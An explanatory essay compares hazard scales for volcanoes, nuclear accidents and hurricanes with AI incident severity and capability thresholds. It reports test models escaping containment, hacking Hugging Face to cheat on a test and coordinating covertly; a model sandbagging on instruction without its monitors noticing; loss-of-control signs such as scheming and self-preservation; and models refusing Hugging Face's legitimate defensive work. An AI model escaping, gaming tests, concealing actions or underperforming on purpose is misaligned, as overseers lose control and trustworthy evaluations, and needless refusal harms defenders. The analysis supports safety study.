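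Larsen and colleagues take this into account and still favour a limit. They think that slowing one source of progress buys time, and that companies could add further limits once a first one existed. They worry more that researchers would keep finding better training methods while the limit was in force, so capabilities could jump if a company broke the limit or someone stole the methods. Pachocki's proposal is also broader than some replies suggest, since Pachocki refers to "perplexity and other measurements" and acknowledges that perplexity misses advances outside pretraining. The real disagreement is about whether to adopt a limit on loss before companies have agreed on the other measurements. The case for adopting it first is weak if those measurements are nearly ready, but gets stronger the longer they will take.

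Kaplan would add a capability score measured after all training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors working within the companies would check the results. Constantin notes that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be or who would enforce it.

With several measures, the companies would also need a rule for combining them. If crossing any one limit meant stopping, a company would gain little by manipulating its loss, because it might still have to stop because of its capability score. But this rule would produce more false alarms. If each of four measures had an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly triggering a stop in a given year, the chance of at least one false alarm that year would be about 34 percent.

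## Should harm already done be graded on the same scale as danger to come?

AI capability levels and the proposed limits on perplexity concern harm that may come. Volcanologists and nuclear regulators also grade events that have already happened, and several groups now do the same for AI. Some of these groups put past harm and future danger on one scale, so it is hard to tell whether a high level means people were hurt or could have been.

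### The Volcanic Explosivity Index

The volcanologists Chris Newhall and Stephen Self published the Volcanic Explosivity Index in 1982 so that researchers could compare eruptions across centuries, partly to study their effect on climate. Records of most old eruptions are patchy, so Newhall and Self combined several clues, including the volume of ash and rock, the height of the plume and the words witnesses used. If the records showed only that an eruption was explosive, they gave it a default level of 2. They rated more than 8,000 eruptions.

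| Level | Volume of ash and rock thrown out | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Less than 10,000 cubic metres | Quiet lava eruptions, common in Hawaii |
| 1 | 10,000 to 1 million cubic metres | Stromboli's regular small explosions |
| 2 | 1 to 10 million cubic metres | Whakaari, New Zealand, 2019 |
| 3 | 10 to 100 million cubic metres | Nevado del Ruiz, Colombia, 1985 |
| 4 | 0.1 to 1 cubic kilometre | Eyjafjallajökull, Iceland, 2010 |
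| 5 | 1 to 10 cubic kilometres | Mount St Helens, United States, 1980 |
| 6 | 10 to 100 cubic kilometres | Pinatubo, Philippines, 1991 |
| 7 | 100 to 1,000 cubic kilometres | Tambora, Indonesia, 1815 |
| 8 | More than 1,000 cubic kilometres | Toba, Indonesia, about 74,000 years ago |

Mount St Helens threw out about 1 cubic kilometre of material, only just enough for level 5 on the Volcanic Explosivity Index, and killed 57 people. Pinatubo threw out about ten times as much and killed about 850. Nevado del Ruiz threw out less than a tenth as much as Mount St Helens and killed about 23,000. Hot debris from the eruption melted part of the summit ice, and the water picked up ash and rubble as it ran down the valleys. More than two hours later, the mud buried the town of Armero. The death toll depended on the ice, the shape of the valleys and people still being in the town, none of which the index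 measures.

The index also leaves out lava and gas. The 1783 Laki eruption in Iceland is rated 4, but it released about 15 cubic kilometres of lava and enough poisonous gas to kill much of the island's livestock. About a fifth of Icelanders died in the famine that followed.

None of this matters much to a researcher who wants to know how often large explosions happen. But officials can't use the index as a warning, because an eruption has no level until it is under way, and the level can rise as more ash comes out. The people of Armero could not have learned about the mudflows even from a perfect forecast that Ruiz would produce a level 3 eruption. Geologists had published a hazard map about a month before the eruption that did show mudflows reaching the town. Observatories issue their warnings through separate alert levels.

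### Fukushima and the nuclear scale

The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) runs from level 1, an anomaly, to level 7, a major accident. The International Atomic Energy Agency and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency introduced it in 1990. Regulators separately rate an event's harm to people and the environment, the damage inside the plant, and the loss of safety layers meant to prevent accidents. The highest of the three results becomes the event's rating. Each level is meant to be about ten times as severe as the one below.

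On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami knocked out the cooling systems at the Fukushima Daiichi plant. Japan's nuclear regulator provisionally rated the accident level 4 the next day, raised the rating to 5 for three of the reactors on 18 March, and gave the whole site a 7 on 12 April. Most of the radioactive material had escaped in March, so the last change reflected better estimates of the release more than worsening conditions at the plant.

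Chernobyl was the only other accident at level 7, and news organisations around the world reported that Japan had given Fukushima the same rating. Japanese officials tried to explain the difference between the two accidents. The regulator estimated that Fukushima had released the equivalent of 370,000 terabecquerels of radioactive iodine into the air, and a second government body estimated 630,000. The figure for Chernobyl was 5.2 million, so Fukushima's release was 7 to 12 percent as large. Level 7 begins at several tens of thousands of terabecquerels and has no upper limit. If the scale had continued upwards in tenfold steps, the two accidents would have been about one level apart.

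The geophysicist David Smythe proposed a continuous replacement later that year. The formula resembles earthquake magnitude:

magnitude = log₁₀ (20 × R)

where R is the release into the air outside the plant, in terabecquerels of iodine or the equivalent. On the Japanese estimates, Fukushima comes out at 6.9 or 7.1 and Chernobyl at 8.0. Smythe objected that INES has no room at the top, mixes the size of an accident with its effects, and works more as a public relations tool than as a scientific measure. Spencer Wheatley, Benjamin Sovacool and Didier Sornette later compared INES levels with the financial cost of accidents, and calculated that Fukushima would need a level of 10 or 11 to be consistent with the rest.

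Defenders of INES can reply that a magnitude conveys less of what the public needs to know. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, about half of a reactor core melted, but only about half a terabecquerel of iodine escaped. That iodine alone gives a magnitude of 1, but the accident is rated 5 on INES because of the damage to the core. A magnitude also doesn't reflect where the material goes. At Fukushima, the wind blew most of it out over the Pacific. Regulators can also often see that a core is badly damaged long before anyone can estimate the release.

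Smythe's criticism of the top level still seems right. Japan had a reasonable estimate of the release by 12 April, and publishing a magnitude beside the INES level would have shown the tenfold difference in the headline figures. The two Japanese estimates differ by 70 percent, but the corresponding magnitudes differ by only 0.2.

*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) points out that a convention adopted five months after Chernobyl requires a country to report any accident whose radiation could cross a border, however mild the accident is at home. A government therefore doesn't rely on INES to decide when to alert its neighbours, and can warn them before settling the rating.

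### Scales for AI incidents

The MIT AI Incident Tracker is the closest AI counterpart to the volcanic index. It uses reports that people submit to the public AI Incident Database and covers 1,600 incidents, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*. A language model reads the reports and rates each incident on 13 kinds of harm, using five levels from Negligible to Catastrophic.

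In *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, the tool's developer, Mylius (2025), estimated from spot checks of an early version that a human would have rated about 20 percent of incidents one or two severity levels higher or lower. Two levels is the difference between minor and severe. The model has since improved, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy* reports that the model now agrees with the experts' consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other. Mylius also warned that the levels are not equivalent across kinds of harm, so a 3 for privacy can't be compared with a 3 for physical injury.

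Some of the levels are very wide. MIT FutureTech, a research group, published definitions for the survey by Saeri and colleagues, which used the five levels to forecast harm, and based them partly on Mylius's work. Level 3 for physical harm covers 1 to 99 deaths, and level 4 covers 100 to a million. An accident that killed 150 people would therefore share a level with one that killed 900,000, a far larger gap than the one between Fukushima and Chernobyl.

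The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, grades signs of danger instead of damage. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) borrows a method from intelligence agencies, which list the signs that would precede an attack and then watch for them. The paper defines loss of control as occurring when an AI system has strayed so far from its authorised limits that its operators can no longer prevent, contain or reverse the results. Its seven signs are scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, acquiring resources without permission, pursuing the wrong goal in unfamiliar situations, and gradual drift in behaviour.

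| Level | What people have observed |
|---|---|
| 0 | No signs in research, testing or real use |
| 1 | Signs only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings of the same sign |
| 3 | Several incidents in real use that follow a consistent pattern |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more signs in one case, strategic concealment and measurable harm |
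| 5 | Controls fundamentally compromised, corrections that don't work, and harm at scale |

Verma says in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* that the levels should help policymakers see when to pause and intervene. The levels are therefore meant to warn, even though the evidence for them comes from past events.

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) sorts loss of control by how severe and lasting the harm is. A deviation causes some harm but falls below the threshold for a national-level event in American risk assessments. Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult to contain, and strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible.

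Gomez and colleagues asked when a country should involve others in an incident. They compared eight systems for handling incidents, from fields including public health, banking and aviation, and drew up eight questions for an assessor to ask in order. The questions cover whether AI helped cause the incident, how bad the harm is, whether it is spreading across borders and whether it is reversible. The answers determine whether to escalate the incident internationally, send other countries an alert, or take no international action.

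Three kinds of incident lead to escalation before anyone has confirmed harm: help with weapons of mass destruction, theft of a model's weights, and a developer's loss of control over a model. Gomez and colleagues modelled this rule on the World Health Organization's, under which a country must report even a single case of smallpox. A developer who learns that someone has stolen its model's weights may never find out what the thief does with them, so requiring confirmed harm could delay escalation too long.

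### One break-in on two scales

In July 2026, several models that OpenAI was testing, including GPT-5.6 Sol, escaped their closed test environment. They broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and data, to cheat on a cybersecurity test. OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) reports that no customer data was stolen. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the models used a secret messaging board to coordinate the attack, and OpenAI discovered the breach a week after it happened.

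On a scale like the tracker's, the break-in does not rate highly. Nobody was injured, so physical harm is at level 1, and privacy harm is probably at level 1 too. The financial loss would be level 2 if investigating and repairing the breach cost more than $10,000, and level 3 if it cost more than $1 million. An assessor who took the highest of these levels would most likely rate the break-in 2 or 3 out of 5.

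The same event has most of the features of level 4 on the Institute for Security and Technology's scale. The models gained access without permission, pursued a good test score by means OpenAI had not intended, and coordinated in secret. The event therefore shows at least three signs, along with concealment and measurable harm to another company.

However, an assessor could argue for level 1, because the models were in a test and level 1 is for signs seen only in research or controlled evaluations. The definitions don't settle how to rate a test that reaches another company's computers. They also leave open whether level 4 requires everything on its list, including widespread incidents, or only some of it. Level 4 seems the better rating, because Hugging Face was not part of the experiment and the evaluation was clearly no longer controlled.

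The two ratings differ because one measures how much damage the models did and the other how far control over them had failed. An insurer needs the damage rating, but a regulator deciding whether OpenAI should keep training more capable models needs the control rating, and a damage rating of 2 would badly mislead it. Even scales for loss of control can disagree. Stix and colleagues would presumably call the break-in a deviation, their mildest category, while the rules that Gomez and colleagues propose would send it straight to international escalation because the developer had lost control.

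Existing law is closer to the insurer's view. California's SB 53, which covers the most capable models, counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it kills or injures someone. A separate clause covers models that deceive their developer to get around the developer's controls, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

### Near misses and diffuse harms

The Hugging Face break-in caused some damage, but a near miss may cause almost none, which puts it at the bottom of any scale of harm already done. In January 2026, researchers from the security company Wiz took less than three minutes to get into an exposed database belonging to Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The database held about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens, which work like passwords for software, and some of the agents had permission to handle money. The researchers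 reported the flaw, and the exposure ended within hours. Gomez and colleagues rated the actual harm at level 2 or 3 and the harm criminals could have done at level 4 or 5.

Nuclear regulators rate near misses by counting the safety layers that were lost. A 1989 fire at the Vandellòs plant in Spain disabled several safety systems but released no radiation, and it was rated level 3 on INES, the international scale for nuclear events. Level 3 is the highest rating an event can get for lost safety layers alone, which keeps near misses below serious accidents. But level 3 also includes events in which a worker suffers radiation burns, so readers can't tell from the number alone whether anyone was hurt.

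An older scale from the AI Incident Database gives harm that "nearly occurred" the same rating as harm that did, at every level from Minor upwards. Someone who counted its Severe incidents could not tell how many had killed or gravely injured anybody.

Diffuse harms are underrated for a different reason. Assessors rate incidents one at a time, so if 20 accidents involving the same AI system each killed ten people, each accident would be level 3 on MIT FutureTech's definitions, although a single accident that killed 200 would be level 4. European banking rules avoid this by requiring firms to add up computer failures that have the same cause and occur within six months. Gomez and colleagues suggest similar periods for AI, of about 30 days for a shared technical fault and 90 days for the same behaviour in different companies' models.

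Adding up harms doesn't help if the scale has no suitable category. In January 2026 xAI's Grok chatbot was producing about 6,700 sexualised images an hour of people who had not consented. Gomez and colleagues say at one point that the combined harm reaches level 4 or 5. But when they applied the numerical definitions, which count things such as deaths and dollars, it reached level 3 in several categories and level 4 in none. They escalated the case only because the harm had spread across borders. They conclude that the severity test barely works for manipulation and psychological harm. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, by Gomez and Machado, adds loss of control to the list of areas where definitions are weakest.

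The MIT tracker now has categories for psychological harm, child sexual exploitation and damage to people's knowledge of what is true, which fills part of this gap. It still rates individual incidents, though, and some harms can't be tied to a particular incident. OpenAI has reported that about 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users, more than 500,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. No one can say when that began or which conversations caused it, and some of these people would have been ill anyway.

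Gomez and colleagues would treat such harms as banks treat fraud, by measuring the usual rate and raising the alarm when it climbs. With a limit of 0.1 percent, for example, a rise from 0.07 to 0.11 percent would trigger a review. This is more useful than an alarm that never stops, but it treats half a million affected people a week as normal, and someone would still have to decide whether that is acceptable.

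### Shared levels, separate ratings

The best argument for a common scale is that it lets people check forecasts. Saeri and colleagues' experts gave probabilities for five levels of harm by 2030, and the tracker uses closely related levels for harm that has already happened. In principle, researchers could compare the two to see whether the experts were too worried or not worried enough. They would first have to add up the harm from individual incidents, because the experts forecast total harm from each kind of risk.

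That argument supports defining severity the same way for past and possible harm, so that "severe" means the same amount of harm in a report and in a forecast, but it doesn't support giving both a single rating. A forecast needs a probability as well, which a rating of past harm doesn't, and someone who sees only "level 4" can't tell whether the harm has already happened. The OECD's *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024) uses different names for the two, listing incidents, serious incidents and disasters under actual harm, and hazards and serious hazards under potential harm.

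Rating each incident twice on the same scale, once for harm done and once for harm possible, would combine these advantages. Moltbook's entry could read "harm done: 2 to 3; harm possible: 4 to 5", as Gomez and colleagues described it. The second rating is much easier to dispute, because people can imagine a way for almost any data leak to have ended in catastrophe. A company would have good reason to rate the possible harm lower than its critics do.

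The nuclear approach partly answers the question, because assessors can establish which protections failed more easily than they can agree on what might have happened next. For the Hugging Face break-in, they could record that the closed environment failed to contain the models and that OpenAI's monitoring missed the breach for a week. They could then ask which remaining protections, if any, would have stopped the models from pursuing a more dangerous goal than a test score.

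## What if nobody can tell whether a line has been crossed?

After an eruption, assessors can measure the ash, and after a computer break-in, they can list the machines the intruder reached. A company rating a new AI model has to judge what other people could do with it, and sometimes it can't. In 2025 Anthropic could not tell whether a model had crossed one of its thresholds, and in 2026 OpenAI had the same problem. Each company decided to treat its model as if it had crossed the threshold.

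### Exact thresholds and meaningful ones

Scale designers can define a threshold by describing the danger itself or by choosing an easily measured stand-in for it. Hurricane categories and the European Union's threshold for training computation use stand-ins, while AI companies' capability levels describe the danger.

| Threshold | What an assessor has to establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
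| Category 4 hurricane | Sustained wind of at least 130 mph | Leaves out surge and rain |
| "Systemic risk" model in the EU's AI Act | More than 10²⁵ operations in training | Only loosely related to what the model can do |
| Anthropic's lower biological threshold | Whether the model could help people with basic training to make and use a weapon | Nobody can safely run the direct test |

Even exact thresholds sometimes need correcting. The National Hurricane Center estimates a storm's wind to the nearest five knots, then converts it to other units and rounds again. Until 2012, a wind of 115 knots was in Category 4, but its equivalent of 132.3 miles an hour rounded to 130, which was in Category 3. Forecasters avoided the contradiction by publishing an incorrect 135 miles an hour. At the upper end, 135 knots was in Category 4 but the equivalent 250 kilometres an hour was in Category 5. In 2012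 the Center widened Category 4 by one mile an hour at each end, to 130–156, which removed both contradictions without changing any storm's category.

Anyone with a calculator could find that fault and check the fix. But the fix didn't make the boundary more meaningful, because a 130-mph wind does hardly more damage than a 129-mph one.

The EU's line is exact in the same way, and a developer can work out its position before training starts. For a language model, engineers use the approximation

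operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where the parameters are the model's adjustable numbers and the tokens are those in its training text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the line. With 17 trillion tokens it takes 1.02 × 10²⁵, and the law presumes that it poses a systemic risk, although few tests would find much difference between the two versions.

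The line also changes in meaning as training methods improve. If the computation needed for a given level of ability halved every year, a model that took 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations in 2024 would take 4 × 10²⁴ in 2026. That is below the line, so a developer could sell the same abilities without the extra duties. European lawmakers allowed for some of this by letting the European Commission move the line or add a model below it to the category. In practice, the line mostly determines who has to make the case, because a developer whose model is above it can argue that the model poses no systemic risk but has to supply the evidence.

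A threshold for AI helping amateurs make a biological weapon describes something people fear, but testing it directly would mean asking amateurs to make one. Testers use safer tasks instead, and they need a cut-off score for each. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the results of four tests for the company's High level in biology. Most of the cut-offs are roughly the 80th percentile of expert scores.

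| Test | Cut-off | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting virology experiments | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Correcting published laboratory protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Hands-on knowledge, multiple choice | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Correcting unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra passed three of the four tests, but it passed the multiple-choice one only because OpenAI counts a refusal as a correct answer, cautiously assuming that the model could have answered. OpenAI also thinks the last two tests may have become too easy to be informative. Without them, Astra has one score above the cut-off and one below. OpenAI treated the model "precautionarily" as High and said that laboratory studies might change that decision. A meaningful threshold therefore still depends on precise proxies, and choosing them takes as much judgement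 as choosing 10²⁵ did.

### Anthropic's zone of ambiguity

Anthropic had run into the same difficulty in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It had not established that the model could seriously help amateurs with a biological weapon, but it could no longer rule this out as it had for earlier models. It activated its ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution.

In February 2026 Anthropic described its position as a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it had lost its best argument that the risk was low. But passing them didn't show that the risk was high. Anthropic looked for stronger evidence, including a long trial in a working laboratory, and the results were still ambiguous. By the time such a study ends, a more powerful model is usually available.

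Even with that delay, a trial can show that a model has crossed a threshold, but it will seldom show in time that the newest model hasn't. If an older model gave amateurs a lot of help, a more capable successor very probably would too, whereas a finding of little help is almost no evidence about the successor. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 only two months after assessing Mythos 5.1, which leaves little time for a trial lasting several months.

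The precaution worked within the company. Anthropic reports that the ASL-3 standard pushed it to build better filters, and that it could afford them. It had also hoped that crossing a threshold would give it evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act, but uncertainty about whether the threshold had been crossed weakened its case. The possibility that a model might be dangerous is a good reason for its developer to add filters, but a weak argument for asking competitors to do the same. With storms, mayors of neighbouring towns can agree that a storm is Category 4 even if they disagree about whether to evacuate.

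### Astra: from "cannot rule out" to release

OpenAI faced this problem with Astra, a model still in development. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on 7 August 2026, reports that after several days of tests the company could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical, the top level of its scale, in cybersecurity. A model can reach that level by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or by planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on protected targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI had rated its earlier models no higher than High.

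The company paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules. It also began monitoring all use of the model as an agent, and arranged for government agencies and safety organisations to test it.

These measures overlapped with OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face break-in, which did not involve Astra. The company stopped some training for two weeks after the break-in. On 18 August OpenAI said its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold and many Astra tasks remained paused. It restarted the large run on 28 August. Because the delays had two causes, nobody outside the company can tell how much of the caution came from the rating.

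On 1 September OpenAI moved from "cannot rule out" to a firm rating. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra was the first model the company had placed at the Critical level. Astra had got full marks on a public test of exploiting known flaws, but those flaws might have been in its training data, so OpenAI built a new test from more recent ones. Astra again did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's specialists also tested the model on a widely used browser and operating system, supervising it for safety but giving it no hints. It found previously unknown flaws in both and turned them into working attacks.

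An outside laboratory's results match the rating less closely. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any of the hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, one with all its defences in place. OpenAI's definition requires success against "many hardened real-world critical systems".

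Some of the disagreement may come from how the two groups ran their tests. OpenAI's specialists let Astra use the web and direct up to 64 copies in parallel, while Irregular tested it without the public internet. The word "hardened" also has no agreed meaning, and readers could fairly ask whether one browser and one operating system count as "many" systems. The rating still seems defensible on the published evidence, because the attacks Irregular recorded also reached mobile phones and cloud databases.

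OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, with several layers of safeguards. OpenAI had trained Astra to refuse harmful requests, and separate classifiers checked conversations and blocked dangerous answers. Another system monitored the model's reasoning and could stop a task if Astra seemed to be exceeding its instructions. Accounts that looked risky got a stricter version.

At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities. OpenAI planned to extend access through Daybreak Blue, its programme for vetted defenders. When OpenAI tested whether Astra could write sample attacks to prove that flaws were real, it completed 2.4 percent of tasks with the standard safeguards and 92 percent with Daybreak Blue access. The underlying model and its Critical rating are the same in both cases.

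The timing is open to criticism. OpenAI released Astra two days after the firm rating and published the full evidence only on the day of release, so outsiders could not examine it first. OpenAI could reply that it had been preparing safeguards for a Critical model since 7 August. That early start is a good defence of the safeguards, but it doesn't help outsiders who wanted to check them.

Defenders complained instead that the limits would block legitimate work. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted this would happen to some work by agencies and businesses. Hugging Face had already had this problem. It tried to use Anthropic's models against the July break-in, but they refused, so it turned to a Chinese open model (Forlini, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features*, 2026).

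### What happened to the uncertainty in the news

The first news reports kept OpenAI's uncertainty. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quoted "cannot rule out" in its opening sentence, and SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reveals upcoming Astra model may possess 'critical’ hacking capabilities* (2026) kept "may" in its headline. Evidently, journalists can keep a short, plain statement of uncertainty, even in a headline.

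Reporters had more trouble with the firm rating. On 1 September Axios called Astra a "critical" cybersecurity risk and said that no model had posed such a risk before, although the level describes capability before safeguards. Forlini correctly described the level as a capability threshold, but also noted that Astra, which refused 91.5 percent of requests in one test, complied with the other 8.5 percent. OpenAI had built that test from prompts designed to defeat earlier models and ran it without the other safeguards, so ordinary users would succeed far less often.

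After the release, Fadilpašić (2026) wrote in the headline of *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* that OpenAI "releases it anyway". The phrase suggests that a Critical rating should prevent release, but OpenAI's framework allows release once the company judges the safeguards sufficient. The OECD's *OpenAI Deploys GPT-6 Astra Amid Cybersecurity Concerns* (2026), an entry in an international monitor of AI incidents and hazards, mentions both the restricted access and the model's hacking abilities.

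The biology section of OpenAI's system card describes Astra's High rating as precautionary, but the summary a little earlier says the company "determined" that Astra reaches that level. Someone who read only the summary would think the biology and cybersecurity ratings rested on equally firm findings.

### Acting as if a model has crossed the threshold

Anthropic and OpenAI both followed the rule of treating a model as past a threshold unless they could show it wasn't. To illustrate the rule's drawback with invented numbers, suppose developers test 100 models, 10 of which are actually past the threshold.

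| Test result | Models past the threshold | Models below it |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly above | 4 | 0 |
| Unclear | 5 | 27 |
| Clearly below | 1 | 63 |

Developers who act only on clear proof add safeguards to four models. They raise no false alarms, but they miss six dangerous models. If they also act on unclear results, they add safeguards to 36 models and miss only one dangerous model, but 27 of the 36 are false alarms.

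Whether the rule is worthwhile depends on what each kind of mistake costs. If an unnecessary set of safeguards costs $50 million in delay and lost business, the 27 false alarms cost $1.35 billion, or $270 million for each of the five misses avoided. If severe harm costs $200 billion, near the bottom of OpenAI's range, the rule pays for itself when an unprotected dangerous model has more than about a 1 in 740 chance of causing such harm.

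The rule's trade-off improves as models in general become more capable. If 50 of the 100 models were past the threshold and the test worked equally well, the rule would avoid 25 misses and raise only 15 false alarms. The trade-off worsens as the tests stop distinguishing between models. If every one of the original 100 models passed the quick tests, all the results that used to be clearly below the threshold would become unclear, and developers would add safeguards to every model. Extending safeguards to the newly unclear models would catch one more dangerous model but raise 63 more false alarms, and the chance of harm needed to justify it would rise to about 1 in 63. The rating would also no longer show which models were dangerous, which is roughly what had happened with Anthropic's quick biology tests.

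The best argument for the rule is that an unnecessary precaution is much easier to undo than the harm from a missing one. A developer can relax an unnecessary filter, but it can't recover stolen weights or undo an attack. The rule also puts the burden of proof on the developer, which has the model and the money to test it. In Astra's case, three more weeks of testing supported the precaution.

OpenAI applies similar logic to its internal monitoring, where it seems easier to defend. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that the most serious kind of alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. A mistaken pause wastes hours of computing time, and staff can usually look at what the model did. With a capability threshold, it may stay unclear for a year whether a model has crossed it, and the safeguards inconvenience users throughout.

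Another argument against the rule is that a developer can follow it exactly while setting a low standard for ruling something out. For example, OpenAI concluded that Astra did not need Critical safeguards for biology because it scored below the cut-off on all four tests for that level. Yet OpenAI says that its tests give only a lower bound on what a model can do, and that the cut-offs for the three newest tests were difficult to set. One of those three measures how well the model predicts mutations in viruses that infect bacteria, which is quite different from designing a human disease. The scores make the Critical level less likely, but whether they rule it out depends on a standard of proof that OpenAI hasn't published.

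Low scores may also become less reliable evidence that a model lacks a dangerous capability. OpenAI found that when researchers told Astra to underperform on tests, it could do so without its monitors noticing. This doesn't show that Astra underperforms without being told to. But to rule out a dangerous capability, a developer now also has to rule out deliberate failure, which may be harder than running the original test.

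How faithfully companies follow the rule also depends on how hard the safeguards are to put in place. Anthropic was able to apply ASL-3 safeguards while still unsure whether its model required them, but it may not be able to achieve the safeguards for higher levels on its own. A company that can't provide those safeguards, and can't rule out that its model needs them, would have to stop work on suspicion alone or drop the rule.

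On balance, the rule is sound where safeguards are practical and tests can still distinguish between models. Ratings would be more informative if companies published the state of the evidence next to the level. "Critical, not ruled out" and "Critical, confirmed" would have described Astra accurately in August and September, and both phrases are short enough for a headline. "High, not ruled out" would have included the qualification missing from the biology rating.

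### Warning earlier, and running out of levels

Google DeepMind has tried to make the first decision earlier. In April 2026 it introduced Tracked Capability Levels, which sit below its Critical Capability Levels and cover harm that is significant but less than severe. A model that reaches a Tracked level gets an assessment of the risk remaining after safeguards, and Google DeepMind must judge that risk acceptable before releasing the model externally. A full safety case is required only at the Critical level.

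So far there are two of these levels, one of which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The other covers stealth and situational awareness, meaning a model's ability to get round basic oversight and to work out the circumstances it is running in. A model reaches this second level when those abilities are strong enough that, without further safeguards, Google DeepMind "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". Because the definition includes doubt, the company doesn't have to settle whether the model could do this before it starts regular assessments.

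The GovAI staff member who reviewed the framework thinks this may be the most important of the new levels to get right, and finds it notably vague. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* objects that nobody can tell which tests would show that a model had reached it. The criticism is fair because one assessor might be unable to rule out a loss of control by almost any capable model, while another might rule it out after a few reassuring tests.

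The new levels don't remove the problem, because it can also be unclear whether a model has crossed a lower threshold. But they do make mistakes less disruptive. A false alarm at a tracked level leads to an extra assessment, while one at OpenAI's Critical level can delay a model for weeks. Google DeepMind also has "alert thresholds", which are meant to flag that a model might reach a Critical Capability Level before its next full assessment. These warn that a model is getting close to severe harm, whereas a tracked level marks a smaller harm in its own right. A company needs both, because a model can cause significant harm without being anywhere near the severe kind.

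Google DeepMind has no tracked level for cybersecurity, the area in which OpenAI rated Astra Critical, the top of its scale. OpenAI's ratings can still separate Astra from cheaper models such as GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which it rated High in cybersecurity later in September. But OpenAI has no higher level for Astra's successors, so one that is twice as good at finding flaws will also be rated Critical. Nuclear regulators had the same problem with Fukushima and Chernobyl, which both received the top rating even though Chernobyl was more severe.

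OpenAI could add a level when it revises its framework. A new level would be useful mainly if it required something that Critical doesn't, such as approval from an outside body or a ban on general release. Without a new requirement, a test score would show the increase better. Astra left 140 of Irregular's 226 challenges unsolved, so they can still measure progress, unlike the public test on which Astra got full marks.

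A hospital or a power company still couldn't tell from a higher score how much more danger it faces. To make that possible, OpenAI would have to report how often determined attackers get past the safeguards, how many people have the less restricted version, and how quickly the makers of vulnerable software are fixing the flaws the model finds.

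## How should a rating change as new evidence arrives?

OpenAI took just over three weeks in 2026 to move from "cannot rule out" to a firm Critical rating for Astra. Astronomers waited longer, and in public, in early 2025. The estimated chance that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit the Earth rose for seven weeks to a peak of 3.1 percent, then fell almost to zero in six days, even though the asteroid's path had not changed.

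### Seven weeks of rising numbers

A survey telescope in Chile found the asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024, two days after its closest approach to the Earth. It is about 60 metres wide, large enough to devastate the area around an impact. Groups at NASA, the European Space Agency (ESA) and NEODyS in Italy separately calculate the chance of such impacts. All three soon found about a 0.05 percent chance of a collision on 22 December 2032, according to *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4* (Borzych, 2025), a review for NASA. Their estimates were within 20 percent of one another but fell on either side of the threshold between levels 0 and 1 on the Torino scale. The two European groups therefore put the asteroid at level 1, while NASA put it at level 0 for another two days.

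| Date | NASA's estimate | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 27 December 2024 | About 0.05% | Discovery |
| 21 January 2025 | 0.55% | The estimate kept rising, which is unusual after so many observations |
| 27 January | Just over 1% | All three groups passed 1 percent, and the asteroid went from Torino level 1 to level 3 |
| 29 January | 1.3% | Astronomers formally notified the United Nations |
| 18 February | 3.1% | Peak |
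| 19 February | 1.5% | Overnight observations halved the estimate |
| 20 February | 0.28% | Further observations |
| 24 February | 0.004% | NASA told officials that the threat was over |

Once the estimated chance that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth passed 1 percent, NASA had to notify other American agencies, and the International Asteroid Warning Network had to notify the United Nations. In the days after 21 January, NASA's estimate was about 0.5 percent, NEODyS's 0.89 percent and ESA's 0.99 percent, so one group might soon have passed 1 percent while another remained below it. The groups met to compare how they weighted the observations. Davide Farnocchia, who calculated the orbit for NASA, says in *Potential impactor 2024 YR4* that they agreed small differences were acceptable but that they should all cross 1 percent at the same time.

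The agreement delayed the announcement by a few days at most and kept officials from receiving two contradictory ratings. It also made the joint announcement slightly weaker evidence than three fully independent results would have been, although each group kept its own method. The notice of 29 January was the network's first outside an exercise.

### Why the chance rose before it collapsed

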